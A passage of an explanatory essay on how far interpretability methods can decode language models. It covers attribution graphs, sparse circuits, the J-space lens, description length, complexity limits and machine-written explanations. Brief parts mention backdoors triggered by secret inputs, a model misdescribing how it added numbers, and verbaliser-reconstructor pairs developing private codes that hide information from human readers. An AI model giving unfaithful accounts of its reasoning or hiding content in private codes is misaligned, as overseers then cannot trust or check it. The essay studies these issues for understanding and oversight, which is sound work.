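Lindsey and colleagues also found the item for "6 plus 9" active in a list of academic references, where the model was about to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When they replaced the item with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998. An explanation made up to fit one sum would probably not have predicted this. However, the researchers don't know how the model recognises that a reference calls for addition.

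When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the 1, as people learn at school, but the graph contains no such step.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, whom Ameisen and colleagues cite, describe arithmetic in language models differently. They found that a few wave-like components of the numbers' representations were enough to preserve much of a model's performance. Both descriptions may be of the same computation, though some items in the graphs, such as one for numbers that start with 95, don't fit a description in waves. Ameisen and colleagues say their items aren't necessarily the simplest way to divide up the computation.

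### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is an impression rather than a measurement. They set no standard for "satisfying" and didn't draw the prompts at random from ordinary use. Even in the successful cases, they say, their explanations capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

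Research on rhyming shows that an explanation that works for one prompt may not work for others. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the next line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line leading to "habit" instead. When they inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 random poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned rhymes in only about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the dictionary of features may have lacked the right ones.

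The largest omission is attention. A graph shows what information an attention head carried from one token to another, but not why the head attended to that token. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in French, the items for "opposite" seemed to help produce "large" mainly by changing where attention heads attended, so the graph was missing an essential step. A larger dictionary of this kind wouldn't add that step, because the dictionary replaces only the MLP layers.

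For the MLP layers, some of the unexplained remainder does shrink as dictionaries grow, and some doesn't. The reconstruction error fell with size, though it was still 21.7% for the largest Haiku dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues also measured how much of the influence on an output came through labelled items rather than error terms. They used two scores:

- The completeness score gives partial credit for each important item whose inputs come mostly from other items.
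- The replacement score counts only influence that leads all the way back to the prompt without starting from an error term.

On one sample graph from the 18-layer model, the first score was 0.80 and the second 0.61. The second is lower because the explained share shrinks with each step back. If known items supply 80% of the influence at every step, they account for only 64% (0.8 × 0.8) after two steps. Larger dictionaries improved both scores, but each increase in size brought a smaller gain.

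Another test gave a less encouraging result. The researchers made the same small change in the corrected replacement model and in the original, then compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The differences grew with each layer and were slightly worse for larger dictionaries. So a larger dictionary can reproduce the activations more accurately without better matching how the model computes them.

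The design of the dictionary may explain some of this. To complete an analogy about Copenhagen and Denmark, a version with a separate dictionary for each layer needed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" items, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced them to items at the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But in the chain, "Denmark" items also reinforced the "Copenhagen" ones. If the same happens in the original model, the simpler graph leaves out this reinforcement.

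*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a post by the same group, says of the strategies models learn in training that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do."

### Models trained to have few connections

Researchers can also try to train a model that is less tangled, instead of untangling an ordinary one. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models similar to GPT-2, but with the vast majority of their weights held at zero. A neuron in these models connects to only a few dozen others, compared with thousands in an ordinary model.

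The researchers chose simple tasks and, for each one, removed parts of the model until they had the smallest circuit that could still do it. In one task, the model had to end a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. The circuit for this uses five axes of the residual stream, two MLP neurons and a small part of one attention layer:

1. One axis of the residual stream marks single quotation marks and another marks double ones.
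2. The two neurons, in the first layer, convert this into one signal for "any quotation mark" and another for which kind it is.
3. In layer 10, attention uses the first signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second signal to the end of the text.
4. The model predicts the matching mark.

These connections can do the task with the rest of the model removed, and the model fails without them. The circuit also explains why attention goes to the opening mark, which an attribution graph could not do. Individual axes of the residual stream also have clear meanings here, perhaps because with so few connections it matters which axis a neuron reads from.

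For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger sparse models were more capable and had smaller circuits, so a developer could recover some of the lost capability by adding neurons. But sparse models are inefficient to train, and OpenAI says that ordinary models are fundamentally more efficient to run.

Even in the sparse models, large parts of the computation remain unexplained. For harder tasks, such as tracking what type of data a variable holds, the researchers have partial explanations that still predict the model's behaviour. The sparse models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

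The quotation-mark circuit shows that a transformer can do this task with a handful of parts, but not that ordinary models do it this way. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, small changes to attention changed how networks added numbers, and holding most weights at zero is a much bigger change. OpenAI hopes that the circuits will suggest what to look for in ordinary models, or that someone will find a way to extract sparse circuits directly from those models.

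### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) is the most extensive recent study of large models. It starts from words rather than a learned dictionary, identifying activations that make Claude models more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change in the residual stream at one layer affects the last layer, at the same token and all later ones. A matrix called the Jacobian lists these effects. The researchers average it over many tokens in 1,000 texts, which leaves the effects that are typical across contexts. If J_ℓ is the average for layer ℓ and U is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its last activations into a score for each token, then

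scores = U · norm(J_ℓ h)

gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, where h is the activation and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. Each token therefore has its own direction at each layer. The J-space consists of the activations that one can build by adding together a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this representation, the researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activation contained, then swapped the two amounts. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step like this one, such swaps led Sonnet 4.5 to give the answer that was correct for the swapped-in concept 70% of the time.

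Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model identifies the animal and then computes the number of legs. If the "spider" direction simply contained some of the "8" direction, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The same exchange should also work for different questions if later parts of the model all use the same representation. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language and continent in the model's answers. But the exchange succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or represent them in directions that don't match the number words.

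### What lies outside the J-space

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer. About 25 of its directions are active at a typical token. It carries useful content only in the layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Most features in the researchers' sparse autoencoders lie largely outside it, and many of these track grammar and other routine details.

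That 10% affects the model's answers more than its size suggests. The researchers split the model's representation of a concept, such as a sport, into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part held only 6–7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an example from a category and name it, and swapped the representation of its choice for that of another example. When they swapped only the inside part, the new example was among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped only the outside part, scaled to the same strength, this happened in 5% of trials. As in the XOR network, an explanation that reproduced more than 90% of the variance could miss what determines the answer.

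For other tasks, the part of the model outside the J-space seems to be enough. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

In another experiment, the model read text with lines of roughly equal length. When asked how many characters a line had, it answered 46, but it answered 65 after the researchers replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties. When it was continuing the text instead, the same replacement didn't affect where it broke its lines, and the lens showed no numbers. The model must have kept track of the line length in a form that the lens doesn't detect.

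The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token over a range of layers, except the directions for words the model was about to say. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero. Sonnet 4.5 also became worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at translating, summarising and writing sonnets. But it could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, and its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions barely changed. Anthropic concludes that the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts.

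Dictionaries and studies of neurons cover some of what lies outside the J-space, and not everything inside it has been explained. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens finds 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers of Claude Opus 4.5. This shows the order of the steps, but not how the weights turn 4 and 17 into 21. The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to write.

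The study borrows the term "global workspace" from a theory of how information in the brain becomes available for reasoning and speech. The researchers take no position on whether the models have experiences. *J-Space*, a Hugging Face article that tries to reproduce a small example on an open model, likewise says that the results do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

### Is the unexplained part growing?

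Barez and colleagues call the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it the "interpretability gap". They warn that it may widen as models grow. We can't tell from the published percentages whether it does, because researchers have usually changed the model, the method and the measure at the same time. For example, the 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet is for the residual stream at one layer, while the 21.7% error for Claude 3.5 Haiku is an average over its MLP layers.

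The few direct comparisons between smaller and larger models give mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues used three times as many dictionary items for Claude 3.5 Haiku as for their 18-layer model, but the reconstruction error was still nearly twice as large. Gurnee and colleagues, however, found that swapping the unstated middle step of a question worked in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Larger models may be harder to describe in full even if some of their reasoning steps are easier to find.

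## What would a complete decoding contain, and could one exist?

When researchers score an explanation of a large model as a percentage, they imply that some explanation would score 100%. We can find out what that explanation would need by leaving out one part at a time and seeing what goes wrong. The two-neuron XOR network is enough to test the first few parts.

### Six requirements

A complete decoding would start with a list of the network's parts. The description "it outputs 1 when exactly one input is on" mentions no parts, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to change how the network works.

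The parts also need meanings. Someone who has only the nine weights can calculate any output, but can't say why one of the weights is −2.

A complete decoding would also contain the rules by which the parts combine. Suppose h1 counts the active inputs and h2 marks "both on". If the output is h1 − 2·h2, the network computes XOR. If it is h1 − h2, the same two neurons compute "at least one input is on". Nanda's objection to lists of neurons, in Hindustan Times, was about these missing rules. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divided all the weight matrices of a small language model (67 million weights, four layers) into simple components and traced how strongly the components influence one another. They say they still haven't explained the computation, because the strength of an influence doesn't reveal what operation it takes part in.

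An explanation must also hold on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a fake explanation that doesn't. For each text in the training data, we invent a component that makes the network give the right output on that text, and declare it irrelevant to all others. We then add one last component so that they all add up to the real weights. The result reproduces the network perfectly on the training data, but we can build it without looking inside the network, and it is useless on a new text. As in earlier versions of parameter decomposition, the researchers exclude such fakes by requiring that the output stay the same whichever of the supposedly irrelevant components are removed. The invented components fail this test because they interfere with one another when some of them are left in.

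Rare inputs are the hardest to cover. If a model does something dangerous on one input in a billion, a million random tests will miss it 99.9% of the time, yet the behavior would occur about once a day in a service that handles a billion questions a day. Researchers at ARC have tried to use a network's structure, rather than random tests, to estimate the probability of rare outputs. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods that use the network's internals give better estimates than naive random testing.

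A complete decoding also needs a limit on how much the unexplained remainder can matter. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the combination of supposedly irrelevant components whose removal would most change the model's predictions. They measured the change as the KL divergence between the predictions before and after removal, which is 0 if they are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, so removing some combinations of these components can change the output drastically. But requiring no change at all may be too strict. In a toy case, a thorough enough search can exploit random interference and rule out a decomposition that the researchers would consider correct. They suggest requiring robustness only to the changes that people will realistically make.

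Finally, the explanation has to be in a form that someone can use.

| Requirement | The weights | A label for every neuron |
|---|---|---|
| List of parts | Yes | Yes |
| Meaning of each part | No | Yes |
| Rules of combination | Yes | No |
| Valid on all inputs | Yes | Only if the labels are |
| Limit on the remainder | Yes, nothing remains | No |
| Usable form | No | Partly |

A complete description of a network is trivial to get, because the weights already are one. They lack only meanings and a usable form, and the difficulty is adding these without leaving anything out.

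### Counting what is said and what is left out

Description length puts brevity and completeness on one scale. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) credits the principle to Rissanen (1978) and gives the formula

L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D | M)

Here D is what we want to explain and M is the explanation. L(M) is the number of bits needed to state M, and L(D | M) is the number of additional bits needed to specify D once M is known. If M assigns an outcome probability p, specifying that outcome takes log2(1/p) bits.

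Suppose a network is meant to add three whole numbers from 1 to 10, but gets 10 of the 1,000 possible sums wrong. Its outputs lie between 3 and 30, so stating one with no other information takes log2(28), or about 4.8 bits. Correcting a mistake takes about 15 bits, 10 to identify the sum and 5 to give the wrong answer. Suppose also that any sentence takes 50 bits.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits for the rest | Total |
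|---|---|---|---|
| "The output is a whole number from 3 to 30" | 50 | 4,807 | 4,857 |
| "It adds the three numbers" | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| "It adds the three numbers, except in these 10 cases" | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| "Here are all 1,000 outputs" | 4,857 | 0 | 4,857 |

The vague sentence and the full table score equally badly. The two middle rows tie because the total is the same whether we include the exceptions in the explanation or leave them in the remainder. An exception adds 15 bits to the total whether it is harmless or disastrous, so a low total can't replace a separate check on rare inputs.

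The result depends on what we include in D. For example, we can distinguish a program that adds a and b first from one that adds b and c first only if D includes the activations or the effects of interventions.

The size of an explanation should also be measured in bits rather than parts. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a network could in principle store an entire collection of texts as a string of digits in a single weight. An explanation with five parts may therefore be enormous. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies this measure to sparse autoencoders. It sets an allowed error, then looks for the autoencoder within that limit that takes the fewest bits to transmit.

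Yet the shortest description of a network may not explain how it works. A few lines of code can generate the sums from which the transformer learned to add modulo 113. The training code and the random seed would let anyone with the same hardware and software recreate its weights, and they probably take up fewer bits than any account of its circles and waves. But the reader would have to rerun the training, and would only get the weights back. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that standard measures of complexity assume an observer with unlimited computing power, and so describe people poorly. Bushnaq and colleagues have a related difficulty. They want a short description of the network's computation but know of no general measure for that, and their method instead looks for a short description of the weights that the network uses on each input.

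### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC scores explanations in a similar way, by how surprising a fact remains once we have the explanation. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines the score as

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the things in the explanation that just happened to work out.

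ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its upper and lower halves take the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
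| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each TRUE carries 1 bit of surprise, the same as a coin landing heads. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so knowing that the final gate is an OR reduces the surprise to log2(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits. The explanation in the last row is that the lower half computes the exact opposite of the upper half, which removes all the surprise. If the upper half were "a and b", for example, the lower half would be "not a, or not b". One of the two is always true, so the final OR always outputs TRUE.

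The third row reduces the total by less than a tenth of a bit, although it includes most of the work needed for the fourth. Someone who kept only the observations that produced a large reduction immediately would have dropped it.

ARC judges whether an explanation is good enough by comparing its total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the fact. For tiny trained networks, ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into choosing the weights. For the network with 10 weights, the total was 40 bits: 14 from checking signs and sizes, 4 from comparing multipliers in four regions, and 22 from finding the two near-perfect matches. ARC considers this total plausible for the optimisation involved. The comparison is harder for larger networks because nobody can measure the optimisation directly, and the size of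 the weights gives only an upper limit.

The scores also depend on what we think could have been there instead. Identifying the final OR takes 1 bit if AND was the only alternative, but 4 bits if it could have been any of the 16 possible two-input gates.

Unlike a proof, an explanation of this kind assumes that there is no further structure until someone points it out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but 1/10 is the best guess because nobody knows of a pattern. ARC prefers this approach because it considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. But the estimate may be wrong if the network contains structure that nobody has found, such as a backdoor that makes the network misbehave on a secret trigger. ARC expects to have to build explanations during training, partly to catch backdoors.

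### Six million words

At 20 words each, descriptions of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons would come to 6,144,000 words. That is about ten times the length of *War and Peace*, but shorter than some existing reference works. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would finish in about ten weeks.

Twenty words may not be enough to explain a neuron. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the post accompanying the 2023 study of this model, warns that some neurons may behave in ways nobody can describe succinctly, or represent concepts for which people have no words.

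The descriptions also leave out combinations of neurons. The neurons form 47,185,766,400 pairs, and adding one word about each pair would make the text about 7,700 times longer. At 48 bits a word (six characters, including the space), the existing descriptions take up roughly 300 million bits, compared with 24 billion for the model's 1.5 billion weights at 16 bits each. A catalogue of pairs would take up more than 2 trillion bits, nearly a hundred times as many as the weights, and one that also covered groups of three would be larger still. Description length would therefore rule out either catalogue as an explanation.

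A complete explanation must cover most combinations with general rules and mention individual ones only when the rules don't predict what they do. Whether this is feasible depends on how many exceptions there are. Bushnaq and colleagues took a preliminary look at how their components interact at neurons. The interactions seemed simpler than the worst case, but the researchers call this result far from definitive.

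### Tic-tac-toe and Go

Lillicrap and Kording give the best-known argument that no short explanation exists. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go. People have long tried to distil the game into books, largely without success, and any set of rules leaves out others that would improve a player's game considerably. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that Go has about 10^1600 reasonably probable games, so a fact that ruled out half of them would still leave 10^1599.7.

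They argue that a network that plays Go well has to reflect this complexity, and that one that can do many such things should be even harder to compress. When they wrote, in 2019, researchers could not readily reduce networks for a standard image-recognition benchmark to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people couldn't understand even the reduced networks. Most of the information in such a network is facts about the world, like those about balloons, which don't follow from any general principle. People know roughly 30,000 categories of objects, by one estimate they cite, and possibly megabytes of information about them.

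This sets a lower limit on length, because an explanation that let a reader reproduce all the knowledge in a network would have to contain that knowledge. The example of Go is less conclusive, since the absence of a known set of rules doesn't show that none exists.

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar case in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while people would ideally want an explanation that fits in short-term memory, perhaps a paragraph or less than a kilobyte, a reduction of about a billion to one. If such compression were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably be made much smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 remark that if simple rules could determine whether a picture contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago. Compression also tends to remove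 unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly matter to a model's decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. A study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, took months to find a group of neurons involved in one task, which did worse when the task's format changed slightly. They call the field's returns "roughly nonexistent" and recommend studying patterns across many neurons and adjusting those directly, without a complete account of the mechanism.

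Their verdict on the record now looks too harsh. In 2026, for instance, researchers found unstated intermediate steps inside Claude models as they answered questions, and changed the answers by swapping those steps. But these successes don't rebut the argument about size, because they concern particular steps in particular tasks.

### Facts and machinery

A telephone directory is almost incompressible, yet people understand it completely without memorising it, because they know what an entry means and how to look one up. Similarly, an explanation of how a network recalls 200 capital cities could consist of one account of the lookup and a table with 200 rows. Under ARC's scoring, the table is good enough if no explanation of the memorised facts has a lower total surprise.

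Lillicrap and Kording come close to this position. They suggest that theories of the brain should consist of compact principles and incompressible data, and they hope we will be able to understand how the brain turns that data into computation. But their principles are the anatomy and the rules of learning, whereas the principles in this reply would be found inside the trained network.

The reply works only if facts and machinery can be separated. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds partly by using table entries such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which are both stored facts and part of how it calculates. Skill at Go may consist mostly of thousands of patterns that also fall between fact and machinery, each useful but with exceptions. The argument from compressibility is strong if networks consist mainly of such patterns and much weaker if they consist mainly of facts plus a modest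 number of general operations, but nobody has measured the proportions.

### Explanations with several levels of detail

An operating system is too complex to explain in a paragraph, but programmers can maintain one by reading the files they need. An explanation of a network could also have a short summary with more detail underneath. Bushnaq and colleagues propose a single decomposition that would provide descriptions of different lengths, from one covering only the most important components to one that completely reproduces the model's performance.

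A reader can rely on one part of a decoding only if that part remains correct when combined with the rest. Suppose one set of components explains the network's output on one text, and another set explains its output on a second text. Bushnaq and colleagues want the two sets together to still give approximately the right output on both. In principle, researchers could then merge explanations of single texts into explanations of whole tasks, and eventually of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether their decomposition is robust enough for this.

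Layering only partly resolves the worry about unusual cases. The complete decoding would cover these cases, but the summary would omit them, so a reader has to know when the summary isn't enough. One safeguard would be to measure how much of the output the summary accounts for on each input, and go into more detail when that share is low.

### Gases, weather and steam engines

Another reply to the argument about size is that networks with billions of weights may have compact laws, as gases do.

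Lillicrap and Kording answer that a gas is the wrong comparison. Its atoms are all alike, so swapping any two changes nothing, and they quickly lose all trace of their past. Each cell in a brain may be unique, and its memory effectively goes back to the animal's birth. A compact model may still be useful for something like eye movements, but they argue that it couldn't perform tasks that depend on a complicated world. The objection also applies to trained networks, since their weights differ and store what the networks learned.

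But a law can be useful without reproducing everything. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue for studying networks at a higher level by comparing them to the weather, which meteorologists study without tracing individual molecules. Forecasters still need many measurements in addition to equations that fit on a page. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* draws a hopeful comparison with steam engines, which people built and used before thermodynamics explained them. Thermodynamics gives the maximum efficiency of any such engine, but it doesn't explain why a particular engine rattles. Laws of networks may be limited in the same way. The essay also quotes Olah's less hopeful remark that a large part of the neural network universe may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

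### Could anyone find it?

A short explanation might exist but be too hard to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how the work of finding a circuit grows with the size of the network. They considered networks made of ordinary layers of neurons, like the MLP layers of a transformer. A network of 1,000 neurons has about 10^23 possible circuits of exactly 10 neurons, which is too many to try them all, so the question is whether some faster method always works.

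Many of these questions almost certainly have no fast method that works in all cases. They are "NP-hard", which means that such a method would also give fast solutions to a large family of well-known problems for which nobody has found one. In the table, a circuit "suffices" if it still produces the network's output when the rest of the network is removed.

| Question about a network | Difficulty in the worst case |
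|---|---|
| Does a circuit of at most a given size suffice for one input? | NP-complete (hard, but easy to check a proposed answer) |
| Does one suffice for all inputs? | Harder still |
| How many such circuits are there? | Intractable |
| Which few neurons can we remove to change the output? | NP-hard |
| Which few neurons include at least one from every circuit that suffices? | NP-hard |
| Which neurons are active on every input in one set and none in another? | Tractable |
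| Which circuit suffices for one input and includes at least one neuron that it can't do without? | Tractable |

The problem remains hard even for shallower networks, and even when a circuit close to the smallest is acceptable. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) had already proved related results for abstract models of biological circuits, where even some approximate answers are intractable.

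The last question in the table is easy because we can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit can't do without that neuron, but many of its other neurons may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues think common automatic methods find circuits like this. This would explain why published circuits often contain unnecessary parts, and why circuits that work on the inputs tested can fail on others.

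These worst-case results show that no fast method is likely to work on every possible network, but training produces only some of those networks, and they may be easier to analyze. Deciding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a long logical formula is also NP-complete, yet programs routinely solve large practical instances. Adolfi and colleagues prove that several circuit questions about a single input translate into that problem, so researchers can use the same programs to answer them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automatic circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

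Adolfi and colleagues accept that some trained networks may have a structure that makes general methods work well, but say that the evidence so far is against it. That evidence is mostly the mixed results of existing methods, which could also reflect weaknesses in the methods. A better test would be to look for a quantity that limits the search and stays small in trained networks. In their example, checking whether a behaviour survives the loss of any neurons from a list of 20 requires trying about a million combinations, however large the rest of the network is.

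## Who has to understand, and how much is enough?

A person would need weeks to read a short note on every neuron of GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, and nobody is likely to do that for a large model. If computers can write such notes, search them and answer questions from them, it isn't obvious that any person has to understand the network.

On one view, understanding a network is the ability to predict its outputs, explain a particular answer, repair a fault and build another network that works the same way. On another, it is a grasp of why the network gives the answers it does. The two usually go together. Someone who has memorised the four rows of the XOR table can predict every output of the two-neuron network on those inputs, but she won't know how to make it compute "at least one input is on". Someone who sees that h2 cancels the count will know to change h2's output weight from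 −2 to −1.

The two views disagree when a machine has the abilities. Suppose a program can predict, repair and rebuild any network, but its users can't follow how it does so. If understanding is an ability, the program understands the network, or the program and its users do together. If understanding is a grasp of reasons, the users have only reliable testimony about the network, like a patient who takes a pill on her doctor's advice.

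The main advantage of the ability view is that researchers can test abilities. A grasp of reasons is harder to test, because people can sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with what happened. But any test of ability covers only the cases someone thought to include. A person who knows why a repair works can often tell which later changes would undo it, even if nobody has tried them. Users of machine-written explanations therefore need to know which tests those explanations have passed.

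### Descriptions that machines write and score

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, built on the 2023 study in which GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Working at the research organisation Transluce, they described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their method has four steps for each neuron:

1. Run the model on a large collection of web pages and chats, and collect the excerpts on which the neuron is most active.
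2. Mark the tokens with high activation and give 10 to 20 of these excerpts to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description. Repeat this until there are 25 descriptions.
3. Give each description to another model, the simulator, with 25 new excerpts. Twenty of these activate the neuron strongly and five are random. The simulator sees only the description and the text, and predicts the neuron's activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
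4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations, and keep the description with the highest score.

The random excerpts penalise descriptions that are too broad. The scores for one neuron show how much the candidates can differ:

| Candidate description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
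| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

The machine's descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions that people wrote for a sample of the neurons. Part of this lead may come from the selection in step 4, since the machine had 25 attempts. For a neuron with a score of 0.61, a straight line fitted to the predictions explains only 37% of the variance in its activations (0.61²).

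At about 4.6 cents per neuron, the whole set would cost roughly $21,000. Each neuron has one description for positive activations and one for negative ones, 917,504 in total, and probably no one will read them all. On the ability view, the explainer and simulator have a real but narrow ability. They can often predict when a neuron is active, but the score doesn't measure the neuron's effect on the output. Choi and colleagues also found that some of the model's behaviour depends on weaker activations, which the examples with the strongest activations don't show.

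A person who doubts one of these descriptions can check it against the excerpts. This is harder with *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which labels the items of a sparse autoencoder without example texts. It inserts an item's direction into the activations of a specially trained language model, which then writes a label. The model's only evidence about the item is that direction, a list of numbers that no person can read.

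### Turning activations into text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the whole activation at one token instead of one neuron or dictionary item. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two adapted copies of the language model under study. One, the verbaliser, takes an activation h and writes a text z of a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the text and produces an estimate of the activation, R(z). Training reduces the average squared error:

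loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

When the researchers started from unmodified copies, the verbaliser produced nonsense. They therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the features a language model would probably use to predict what came next. Training both copies on these lists was enough to reproduce 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for texts from which the reconstructor could recover the activation, while a penalty kept its style close to what it had already learned. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reproduced 60–80% of the variance.

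The loss doesn't reward true or even readable statements, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

But the texts often contain false details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA named a source the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims repeated across several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the texts for recurring themes and check any conclusion with another method.

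### Identifying a state without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), Šekrst and Geld objected that a successful reconstruction shows only that a text picks out the right activation. Suppose the text is "active on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'; the model is deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may need only the part about the words. If so, deleting the part about bad news, or replacing it with "the model is estimating the reader's social class", would barely change the reconstruction score.

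An intervention could distinguish these texts, because they imply different model behavior. Šekrst and Geld use the example of a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues found a "Texas" feature active before Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a "California" feature, the model answered "Sacramento". This test could have failed if the feature had played some other role.

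People also give fluent explanations that turn out to be wrong. Šekrst and Geld cite a 2005 experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and the researchers then secretly swapped the pictures. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers could detect the mistake only because they had a separate record of the choice.

The NLA experiments partly answer the objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from the texts one at a time and found that deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the effect was noisy, and all these claims were about the passage the model was reading, not what the model was doing with it.

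The researchers also edited the texts and used the resulting change in the reconstruction to steer the model. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's text and steered the model with the edit, it gave odd numbers more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it probably did more than make a particular word more likely. (The setup was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it reliably through the model's public interface.) Šekrst and Geld reply that the model's internal state affects its choice but could be a record of the instructions instead of a belief about rewards.

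This reply seems right, but it also shows that researchers can test an NLA's claims by intervention. The objection is to treating the reconstruction score as such a test. Šekrst and Geld propose separating the part of a text that identifies a state from the part that describes the state's role, and labeling the description of the role a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test. They also want researchers to report how often the checkable claims are false.

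Other work from 2026 mostly supports them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar system that Chalnev built independently. Its texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) trained verbalisers and reconstructors together in an artificial setting where the truth was known. The pairs consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording.

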